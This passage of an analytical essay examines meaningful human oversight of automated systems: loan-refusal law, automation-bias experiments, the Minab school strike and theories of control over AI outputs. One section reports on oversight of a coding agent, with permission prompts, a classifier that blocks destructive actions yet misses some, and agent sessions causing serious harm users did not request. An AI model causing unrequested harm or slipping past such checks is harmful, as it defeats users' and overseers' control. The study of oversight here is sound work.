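| Knowledge | Enough to weigh up the output | The system's logic, limits and risks, and the relevant data | How to interpret and use the output | The system's abilities and limits, and the danger of automation bias |
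| Power | To go against the recommendation | To alter the decision | To make or change the decision | To override the output and stop the system |
| When | Before the decision takes effect | Before the decision takes effect | While making the decision | Throughout the system's use |
| Proof | The organisation must be able to show compliance | A record of the person's part | No particular record in the definition | Technical documents, instructions and logs |
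| Source of the detail | Regulators' guidance | Draft guidance | Regulations | Statute |

### Two hundred refusals a day

Suppose a bank's software scores loan applicants and marks everyone below a certain score for refusal. A clerk confirms 200 of these refusals a day, which leaves her at most 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. She sees the score and a button, and can open the full application but seldom does. She may refer a case to a colleague but cannot approve a loan herself, and for a month she has confirmed every refusal. The bank has never explained to her how the score works.

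These decisions are almost certainly automated under the GDPR, because she applies the recommendations routinely and has no authority to reverse them. If a credit agency supplies the score, SCHUFA leads to the same result, because the bank draws strongly on it. If the bank calculates the score itself, that ruling is less directly relevant, since there is no separate agency to hold responsible, but the score's practical influence on the decision still counts against the bank. The bank could perhaps rely on the contract exception, but it would have to show that automating the decision was necessary and not merely convenient.

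In Britain, she fails most of the ICO's criteria. The closest example in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is a manager who reads the job applications that software has marked green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager had been trained to review every score, but the ICO still calls the red rejections rubber-stamping. The bank may keep its system, but must offer refused applicants the safeguards.

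She also fails all three parts of California's definition. In practice, the definition often wouldn't apply to a Californian bank, because the state's privacy law exempts personal data that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

Under the AI Act, the bank will be in breach from December 2027 if the clerk is the only person overseeing the model, because she has neither the training nor the authority to do so. If a separate team understands the model, monitors its refusals and can override or stop it, the bank might comply even though nobody properly considers any single applicant.

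Suppose the bank trains the clerk, lets her approve loans and shows her the whole application, but still gives her 200 refusals a day. She has the knowledge and the authority, so whether her involvement counts depends on whether she actually reviews each case. None of the four laws sets a minimum time. Two minutes may be plenty for an applicant with no income but far too little for a self-employed applicant whose income varies monthly. If a proper review took 20 minutes on average, 200 reviews would take about 67 hours, and the bank would need nine clerks.

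Her record would be useful evidence. If 5% of the software's refusals were mistaken and she caught half of those, she would reverse about five a day, or a hundred in twenty working days. A month with no reversals would mean either that mistakes were much rarer than that or that she was missing nearly all of them. The bank could find out which by including some refusals it knew to be wrong among the ones she reviews.

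### Switching off a rule and owing a duty

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, distinguishes two roles for human review. Review can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it can be a legal requirement. In the first role, for example, if a bank clerk is meaningfully involved in a decision, the bank no longer has to offer the safeguards for automated decisions, such as the right to contest a refusal.

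This gives the bank three options. It can pay nine clerks to review the refusals properly, admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards, or keep one clerk and say that she decides. The last is the cheapest if nobody investigates, and applicants are unlikely to prompt an investigation because the bank tells them a person made the decision and they cannot see how long she spent on it.

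The ICO found much the same among employers. Most of those it spoke to regarded their recruitment software as support for human decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that the software often made the decisions. Managers gave real attention to high-scoring candidates, so the same process could involve a person meaningfully for successful applicants and only nominally for the rest. The ICO chose which employers to engage with, so its findings do not show how common the practice is. There is an incentive for nominal involvement wherever a person's involvement removes an obligation. The Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon has the same weakness, because a manufacturer may be able to avoid it by adding a button.

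A rule that applies safeguards only to decisions without meaningful human involvement can also encourage real involvement, since a bank that wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to hire proper reviewers. This works only if regulators check what the reviewers do. The British reform made automated decisions easier to justify, which reduced the incentive to fake human involvement but also the incentive to employ competent reviewers.

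Article 14 largely avoids this problem because a bank owes the duty however many people are involved, so it gains nothing by claiming that a clerk made the decision. The AI Act exempts some listed systems that have no material influence on a decision, but never those that profile people, so a credit-scoring system cannot qualify.

The duty has a different weakness, because overseers who are able to override the system but never consider doing so can satisfy it. A bank could train a small team and give it a stop button but too little time to review anything. The bank's documents would describe what the team could do, and an inspector would have to compare them with the logs to find out whether the team had done any of it.

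From December 2027, an EU bank will have to comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act, and the combination may weaken loan applicants' rights. If the bank has overseers review each loan refusal in order to satisfy the AI Act, it can argue that the refusals are no longer solely automated and that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. An applicant could then lose the right to contest a decision because the bank had improved its oversight. Legislators can prevent this by giving people rights that do not depend on whether a human took part. For example, Article 86 of the AI Act entitles an applicant to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in refusing a loan, even if a person made the final decision.

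## Whether a person's presence changes the outcome

A clerk who confirms a bank's loan refusals protects applicants only if she catches some of the software's mistakes. The statutes on automated decisions and the proposed rules on autonomous weapons assume that a person with enough knowledge, time and authority will catch such mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption on students, officer cadets, officials and doctors, and more recently on people who supervise AI agents.

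The main reason to doubt that a person's presence changes the outcome is automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, summarises earlier research on the two kinds of error this bias causes in people. They make errors of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is right.

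### Experiments with simulated targets

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation of drone strikes. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

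The robot told participants that it could be wrong. In the first experiment, with 135 people, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed. They were right 72.1% of the time initially, but only 53.8% of the time after a disagreement. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed 67.3%, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

These people would have done better with no adviser. But they could not check what the robot told them, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, so it was not foolish to defer to a second opinion they had no particular reason to think worthless. They were not soldiers, and the researchers say the task does not resemble real military targeting.

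In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, classify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In most rounds, the cadets then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

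In the easier rounds, where participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%. Both are far lower than in the drone simulation, although the comparison is rough because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. The guide probably explains much of the difference.

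The cadets also considered how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The young people from the public survey barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may have made the cadets more careful. In their analysis, neither a participant's background in AI nor their score in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice.

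The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This looks too high, because only about half the advice was correct, so people would have rejected most of the correct advice. The figure probably includes participants who kept an answer that already matched the advice.

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's output, can be deadly. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Requiring a person to confirm the machine's decision would not have saved the passengers, because the crew made the error.

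### Officials who work with algorithms

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Requiring it anyway, he argues, makes agencies feel safe in adopting faulty algorithms and makes it easier for both the agencies and the companies that sell the software to avoid responsibility for the harm.

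Research on officials at work gives a more mixed picture:

- In Kentucky, a 2011 law made judges consider a risk score when they set bail. A study of more than a million criminal cases found that the law changed how they set bail but led to only a small increase in releases, and that the judges gradually went back to their old habits.
- In London, independent researchers watched police trials of live facial recognition, which produced 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 of them as not credible. They managed to stop 22 of the other 26 people, and 14 of those turned out to be the wrong person.
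- In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate with the help of a risk score. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score for a time. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval.

The Kentucky judges did not simply follow the scores, but that does not show that their decisions were better than following the scores would have been. The London officers filtered out some bad matches but still stopped more wrong people than right ones. Only the Allegheny staff clearly improved on the machine. They had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit the family.

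Allegheny is a counterexample to any claim that people can never oversee an algorithm, but it is weaker evidence against Green's proposal to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Under that proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Allegheny's hotline might well pass. A team that has never caught an error would have no evidence that its oversight works. Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor California's definition expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors a reviewer catches.

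Few governments have followed this advice. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI. In 2025, Green was still making the practical objection that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

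### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default for most subscribers. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems.

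Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. This alone does not show that they were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

To find out what people miss when they review permission requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had answered 50 or more requests.

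The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it let through, so adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and an AI model did the grading.

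The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Users treat plans differently from commands. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the whole task before the work starts, whereas a command is often one of dozens and may mean little by itself. The rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it does not prove that they spot dangerous ones, because some rejections must be matters of taste.

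### How users supervise agents in practice

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before auto mode became the default. In Anthropic's February 2026 analysis, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

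Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one instruction and the next stop.) Users in general most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

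That is plausible, and such a user may well have more control than one who clicks "approve" a hundred times. But an agent that never stops for permission also gives its user more occasions to interrupt it. The figures do not show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm, or how many problems users missed.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones. Another AI model classified the actions, without access to any checks that customers made later. Still, people seem least involved in the work that is hardest to check. Claude Code makes up for some of this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

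### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting software. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it combines intelligence in one program and cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon used it in the 2026 war against Iran to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

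American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once and planners prepare targets before a war, so people may have had more than 86 seconds to judge each target. But former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

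On 28 February, in the first hours of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. Iranian state media reported at least 175, many of them children.

According to Just Security, a preliminary American inquiry reportedly found that US forces were probably responsible for the strike and that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records of the target were out of date. One person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been identified as a factory and was an approved target. Another person knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

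There were signs that the record was wrong. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems did not share the information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor says reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old pictures with new ones.

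Three sources gave CNN a harsher account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the targeting platform itself contained alerts. Both accounts could be true, since a reviewer may have seen nothing suspicious while someone more senior knew that the data was old.

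The AI's role is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to human error. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. The article's headline claims more than the review reportedly found. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

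News reports also disagree about the role of Claude, which worked with Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

Members of Congress demanded in July that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by late November, so every account of the cause of the strike depends on leaks and anonymous sources.

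On the available evidence, a person formally decided on the strike. The building was reportedly an approved target, and David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His belief did not come from an investigation, but none of these reports describes Maven launching a missile by itself. The Geneva draft on autonomous weapons would therefore probably not have covered the strike.

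If the reports about the old records are right, whoever approved the strike could have refused, but relied on much the same description of the building as the software did. A second or third person reading that record would probably have approved the strike too. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had adopted better checks in recent years, including several sources of intelligence for each target and teams that advise on nearby civilians. Either might have revealed the school, because both use information from outside the target record.

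Better image recognition might not have prevented the reported mistake at Minab, which was about what people used a building for. Software can get that wrong even when it recognises the building correctly. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven's accuracy in identifying objects was roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, though those figures are old.

### Time, information, independence and authority

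The evidence is strongest for giving people information they can use to judge the AI's advice. People resisted wrong advice much better when they had a guide to the aircraft than when they had only a fading memory of a picture. Explanations from the AI help less reliably. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on the AI more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

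The effort of checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An overseer who has to open four files to question a decision but only one to approve it will probably approve too many decisions.

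It is less clear whether giving people more time helps. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, the AI's advice led them to correct 29 mistakes and to abandon 38 correct judgements. The rate of these harmful changes stayed at about 7% under time pressure, but the pressure appeared to make the resulting errors larger. More time could not have helped the people in the drone simulation, because they had nothing to look up. Long sessions also seem to be a problem, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they answered more requests.

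An independent reviewer forms a view that does not come from the machine. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. But the reviewer needs separate evidence too, because participants in the drone simulation also answered first and then deferred to the machine. Working with an AI can also reduce a reviewer's independence over time. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

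Expertise and a personal stake probably help people to stay independent. A survey of research on explainable AI, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, while all four of the others tested experts on the kind of work they do. Thirteen studies are too few to be conclusive, and the tumour experiment shows that experts can have automation bias too.

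Researchers have tested authority least directly. In nearly all of these experiments, participants could overrule the machine and many still accepted its errors, so authority is clearly not sufficient. It is necessary, because a reviewer who notices a mistake but cannot act on it does not change the outcome. The people who have the relevant information also need to have the authority. If CNN's sources are right, the warnings about Minab existed, but those who could have stopped the strike did not act on them. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the hotline staff who examined a family's case could also challenge its score.

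## The three tests applied to the same facts

Different things matter under copyright, patent and weapons law, even when the conduct is the same. A reviewer who spots a machine's mistakes can save lives in a command post, for example, but spotting them will not make her an author. The differences are easiest to see when all three laws are applied to one case. In the case used here, a person states a goal in one sentence, receives four options from a machine, which can be images, molecules or targets, and picks one.

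### Images, molecules and targets

An illustrator asks an image generator for a lighthouse in a storm and keeps the third of four results. She has no copyright in that image. Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, quotes the Copyright Office's view that such an output "reflects the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation". Her choice did not change the picture, which was complete before she saw it.

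A chemist asks a model for a compound that blocks a particular enzyme. The model returns four structures, each with a method for making it, and she picks one. If she chose the structure with the highest score and could not describe it, she lacks the complete idea that the USPTO requires. If she studied the structure and understood how to make it, her position is as unsettled as that of the engineer who read a finished valve design. Mukherjee and Chang discuss a similar case and think a researcher who supplied only high-level objectives might fail the test of conception.

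An officer asks targeting software for air-defence radars that threaten her side's aircraft. The software lists four sites, and she orders a strike on one. The software's role in finding the site makes no legal difference. Her choice can be adequate if she can verify that the site is a working radar, knows which civilians are nearby and has time to think. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes similar conditions from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who says that whoever verifies targets and starts an attack needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable.

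Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker choosing between military objectives that offer a similar military advantage must choose the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. The officer therefore needs to know about the surroundings of all four sites, not only the one she strikes. If her display ranked the sites by military value alone, she could not follow the rule, however long she studied it.

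Picking one option out of four conveys as much information as answering two yes-or-no questions. The illustrator's two answers are a tiny fraction of the information needed to specify a detailed picture, and that fraction is a fair measure of how little of the picture she determined. The officer's two answers decide which people are in danger. Even a single yes or no can give her enough control, provided she knows what she is agreeing to, so the amount of information she contributes is a poor measure of her control.

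### Changing one fact at a time

If the illustrator repeats her request 600 times and gets four pictures each time, she sees 2,400 pictures. Picking one of them conveys only as much information as answering about eleven yes-or-no questions, so she has still specified very little of the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office did not count Allen's 624 prompts as authorship, and it would not count her repeated requests either.

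The number of attempts doesn't strengthen the chemist's claim to be an inventor either, but what she learns between them may. If she works out from the failures that a particular ring of atoms is the problem and specifies what should replace it, she has begun to supply part of the structure herself.

Running the software repeatedly can count against the officer. Suppose it mistakes a certain school for a military site in 1% of its runs, and each run is independent. In 600 runs, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99^600, or about 99.8%. If she keeps running it until the school appears on the list, its appearance is no evidence that the building is a lawful target, and her persistence would suggest that she wanted a pretext.

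**Detailed knowledge beforehand.** The illustrator may have imagined the lighthouse in full detail before she typed anything, but that gives her no claim to copyright. She would have to put the detail into the picture herself, for instance by giving the system a drawing, as Kashtanova did for *Rose Enigma*.

If the chemist had already written down the third structure and a way to make it, she conceived the compound before the model answered.

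The officer most needs knowledge, and she can acquire much of it before the list appears. Devitt proposes that commanders write "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would first work with the system in simulations, slowing down fast systems so people could follow each decision, and speeding up slow ones, such as undersea surveillance, so people stayed alert. The directive would then set out what the system may do.

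Devitt does not specify the legal requirements or operational limits that such a directive would need. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient decides about her own body, while a commander endangers other people who have not consented. But the proposal shows how an officer could judge a list of targets quickly without being careless, as long as the facts she prepared for have not changed.

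**Power to alter parts.** An editing tool can help the illustrator's copyright claim more than any number of new attempts, but being able to move the lighthouse doesn't help if she leaves it where it was. Likewise, to count as an inventor, the chemist has to think of a change, and permission to make one isn't enough.

The officer may be able to change the weapon, the aiming point or the hour of the attack. For example, attacking a radar beside a market may be lawful at three in the morning but unlawful at noon. She must take feasible precautions, so failing to use these options can count against her. Under copyright law, an illustrator who never uses the editing software only misses a chance to become an author.

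**Power to stop.** A publisher can reject a book and a research director can cancel a project, but this power does not make them an author or an inventor. Nor does it make the illustrator an author or the chemist an inventor. For the officer, the power to stop can be essential if a bus may pull up beside the radar before the weapon arrives. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation. But the power to stop is of little use if the officer cannot see the bus, and if the weapon lands within a minute, what she knew when she ordered the strike matters far more.

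| | Copyright | Patent law | Law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Expression the person determined | A complete idea of the claimed invention | Informed judgement about the attack, and the means to act on it |
| When | While the work takes shape | Before only routine work remains | Before the attack, and during it if the facts may change |
| In whose mind | The author's, as far as it shows in the work | The inventor's, for every limitation of the claim | That of the people who plan, order or carry out the attack |
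| Proof | Disclosure of AI material on registration; drafts and edits in a dispute | A signed statement; evidence beyond the inventor's word in a dispute | No application; records of what people knew and did, if anyone investigates |
| If the person did too little | Nobody owns the machine's part | The claim is invalid | The attack may be unlawful, and those responsible may face punishment |

### Why the answers differ

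Copyright and patents are rewards that the public grants by giving up its freedom to copy. This exchange makes sense if the person who receives the right created something. The illustrator spent a few seconds on a picture that already existed. If she could own it, she could stop everyone else from using it, though she had given them very little in return. Both laws therefore need a test of where the work or invention came from.

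A commander receives no exclusive right for finding a radar. The law of armed conflict attaches her duties to the decision to attack, so an officer who takes a target from an ally's list has the same duties as one who spent a month looking for it. If those duties depended on who found the target, a commander could escape them by letting software make the list.

This difference in purpose also explains the treatment of unused powers, because people are rewarded for what they did but can breach a duty by failing to act. It explains much of the timing too. An examiner can decide who should own a picture after it is finished, but a rule that protects the people near a radar has to influence the officer before she fires.

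The purposes of the two laws are less helpful in explaining why the chemist has a better case than the illustrator. A patent reaches further than a copyright, which is a reason to be stricter with the chemist and require her to have the whole idea. Yet she may qualify as an inventor by understanding a complete molecule, while the illustrator would not become the author of a complete picture by looking at it. This is probably because, until recently, a complete design that reached an inventor from outside had come from another person. The doctrine of derivation covered that situation, so judges did not have to decide what should happen if no person had conceived the design.

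The same person can therefore be responsible for something she did not create. Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, cites research on a "credit–blame asymmetry": people readily blame users for harm from AI outputs but hesitate to give them full credit for good ones. Cao considers this a structural disadvantage for users, but some of the asymmetry is fair. If the illustrator's third picture appears to show her neighbour setting fire to the lighthouse, she is responsible for publishing it, even though she did not determine how the flames look.

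### Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking and tracing

Three proposals would replace or supplement these separate tests with something more general. The most influential, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops her from going outside to help an injured neighbour does not respond to reasons in the required way. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not his own.

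Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They then propose two conditions, both of which a system must satisfy to be under meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** The whole system, including its operators, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

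The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would have believed otherwise had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a system that checks for children at a target. The system meets the condition only if it reports children when they are there and would not report them if they were absent. A run of correct answers does not prove that it meets the condition. They describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies perfectly by detecting snow in the background, and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

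*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classical engineering, which measures control by how far the controller's actions cause what the machine does. Under the tracking condition, a person can operate a machine constantly without controlling it, or control it without touching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject the view that someone must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because a commander may not understand a complex new weapon even if the rules require it.

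Tracing requires one person to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Between them, the two groups have all the necessary knowledge, but nobody is in a position to act on it.

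The two conditions work well for the officer with four radars. If the software uses a database that nobody updates, a radar station could become a clinic and the list would stay the same. Unless she has another source, her choice does not track the facts, even if all four sites happen to be radar stations. The conditions also explain why 600 runs would not help her.

The tracking and tracing conditions work badly for the illustrator. A gifted portrait painter can respond to all her patron's reasons, including ones the patron never mentioned, and the patron may understand the painter's abilities and accept responsibility for the result. This satisfies both conditions, but the painter is still the author. Similarly, a carpenter who invents exactly the hinge his customer needs is still the inventor. The conditions identify who should answer for an outcome, not who created it. Santoni de Sio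 and van den Hoven designed them for responsibility, and the other uses they suggest, such as self-driving cars and healthcare robots, also concern harm.

The conditions for meaningful control also cannot replace the rules on attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have it under meaningful control, because its behaviour reflects her reasons, even though they are bad. Her control makes her culpable, but someone still has to apply the law to what she did.

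A premise of the tracking condition is that the relevant reasons favour one option. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that they often do not. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but calling them exactly equal would be odd, since no unit measures both. Suppose the officer has ruled out two of the radars because of the danger to civilians. One of the remaining two protects a port and the other an airfield. Her reasons may support attacking either radar without favouring one over the other.

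Kozlovski examines three ways of deciding which reasons a system should follow: using only good reasons, setting moral limits on where and how the system operates, and ranking reasons by how closely they influence its behaviour. He finds that none solves the problem. A scoring formula could always produce a winner, but it might rely on a made-up unit of measurement. He adds that a true explanation may not justify a choice. For example, if a meal planner recommends a banana because it is creamy, that doesn't explain why it rejected a sweet pear.

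This objection limits the tracking condition but does not defeat it. A system can respond to reasons well enough to exclude unlawful targets, even if those reasons do not favor one lawful target over another. Kozlovski suggests, among other things, that systems detect such cases and refer them to a person. A machine that returns several options can do this, as long as it does not rank them by a score that makes the officer's choice look like a calculation.

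In practice, people who use the phrase "meaningful human control" have not settled on these conditions. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review by Hille, Hummel and Braun, found tracing in 17 of the works it examined and tracking in 12, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential.

### Cao's extension to creative work

Cao argues that the original tracking condition suits art poorly, because artists often discover what they want while working. In Cao's example, a user asks for a cat in boots and receives one. The system has followed the request perfectly, but everything distinctive about the picture may come from the system's default style. Personalisation can make this worse. If a system learns that the user liked blue pictures and keeps offering them, the user may keep accepting them. The system will then get better at predicting the old preference while the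 user forms no new one.

Cao therefore proposes "dynamic-reflexive tracking", which has four conditions:

- The creator's reasons can form and change as the work develops.
- The creator considers these changes and accepts, rejects or revises them.
- The changes make a real difference to what happens next.
- The creator can reject the system's direction and start one it did not offer.

Cao also keeps a minimal form of tracing, in which an identifiable person must understand what the AI system did and be able to answer for the key choices.

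Picking one of four lighthouse images satisfies very little of this, because the illustrator does nothing further with her choice. Six hundred attempts might satisfy all of it if, say, she notices an empty boat in the fortieth, realises that she wants the picture to be about loss, and steers every later version towards that. Someone else might click 600 times until something pretty appears. Cao holds that neither the number of prompts nor the final selection settles authorship, so the answer can differ for these two people.

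Copyright law might give them the same answer, because loss is an idea and the machine may still have determined how the picture expresses it. The two standards can also differ in the opposite direction, since a tourist who takes a thoughtless snapshot usually has copyright in it, but it would be difficult to show that reflection shaped the picture. Cao explicitly says the framework is not a legal test of copyright.

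One objection is that many artists cannot explain their choices. Cao replies that a feeling that "something is wrong here" can count if it shows consistently in what the artist rejects and revises. A second objection is that people invent reasons afterwards. Cao answers with the third condition, that a reason counts only if the work would have developed differently without it. This is a good answer in principle but hard to check. Saved versions can show that the illustrator removed the sailors after the fortieth attempt, but they cannot show that the boat was her reason.

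Cao concedes that articulate creators may explain their work very well without having had much control over it, and offers the framework as a way for creators to examine themselves. It includes fourteen questions, adapted from ones investors ask company founders, such as what kind of impressive output the creator would still reject. Questions like these could help an illustrator notice that she has stopped making decisions, but a government office could not safely grant exclusive rights based on her answers.

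The portrait patron is a problem for Cao too. If she rejects sketches, changes her mind about the pose and redirects the painter, she can satisfy all four conditions. This is not a contradiction, because Cao allows a work to have several authors and does not claim that the conditions are sufficient for authorship. But copyright law has to decide whether the patron is an author at all, and Cao's conditions do not settle that.

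The conditions suit the chemist even less, because she could conceive a molecule in a single moment and her reasons for choosing it would be irrelevant. Some of them could be dangerous for the officer. If she finds new reasons to attack whatever the software lists, she may only be rationalising, whereas an artist may welcome a machine that changes her purpose. But the fourth condition is exactly what the officer needs. She should be able to reject all four targets, look for another or decide not to strike, and a screen with four buttons and no way to decline would make that harder.

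### Mukherjee and Chang: ceasing to trace contributions

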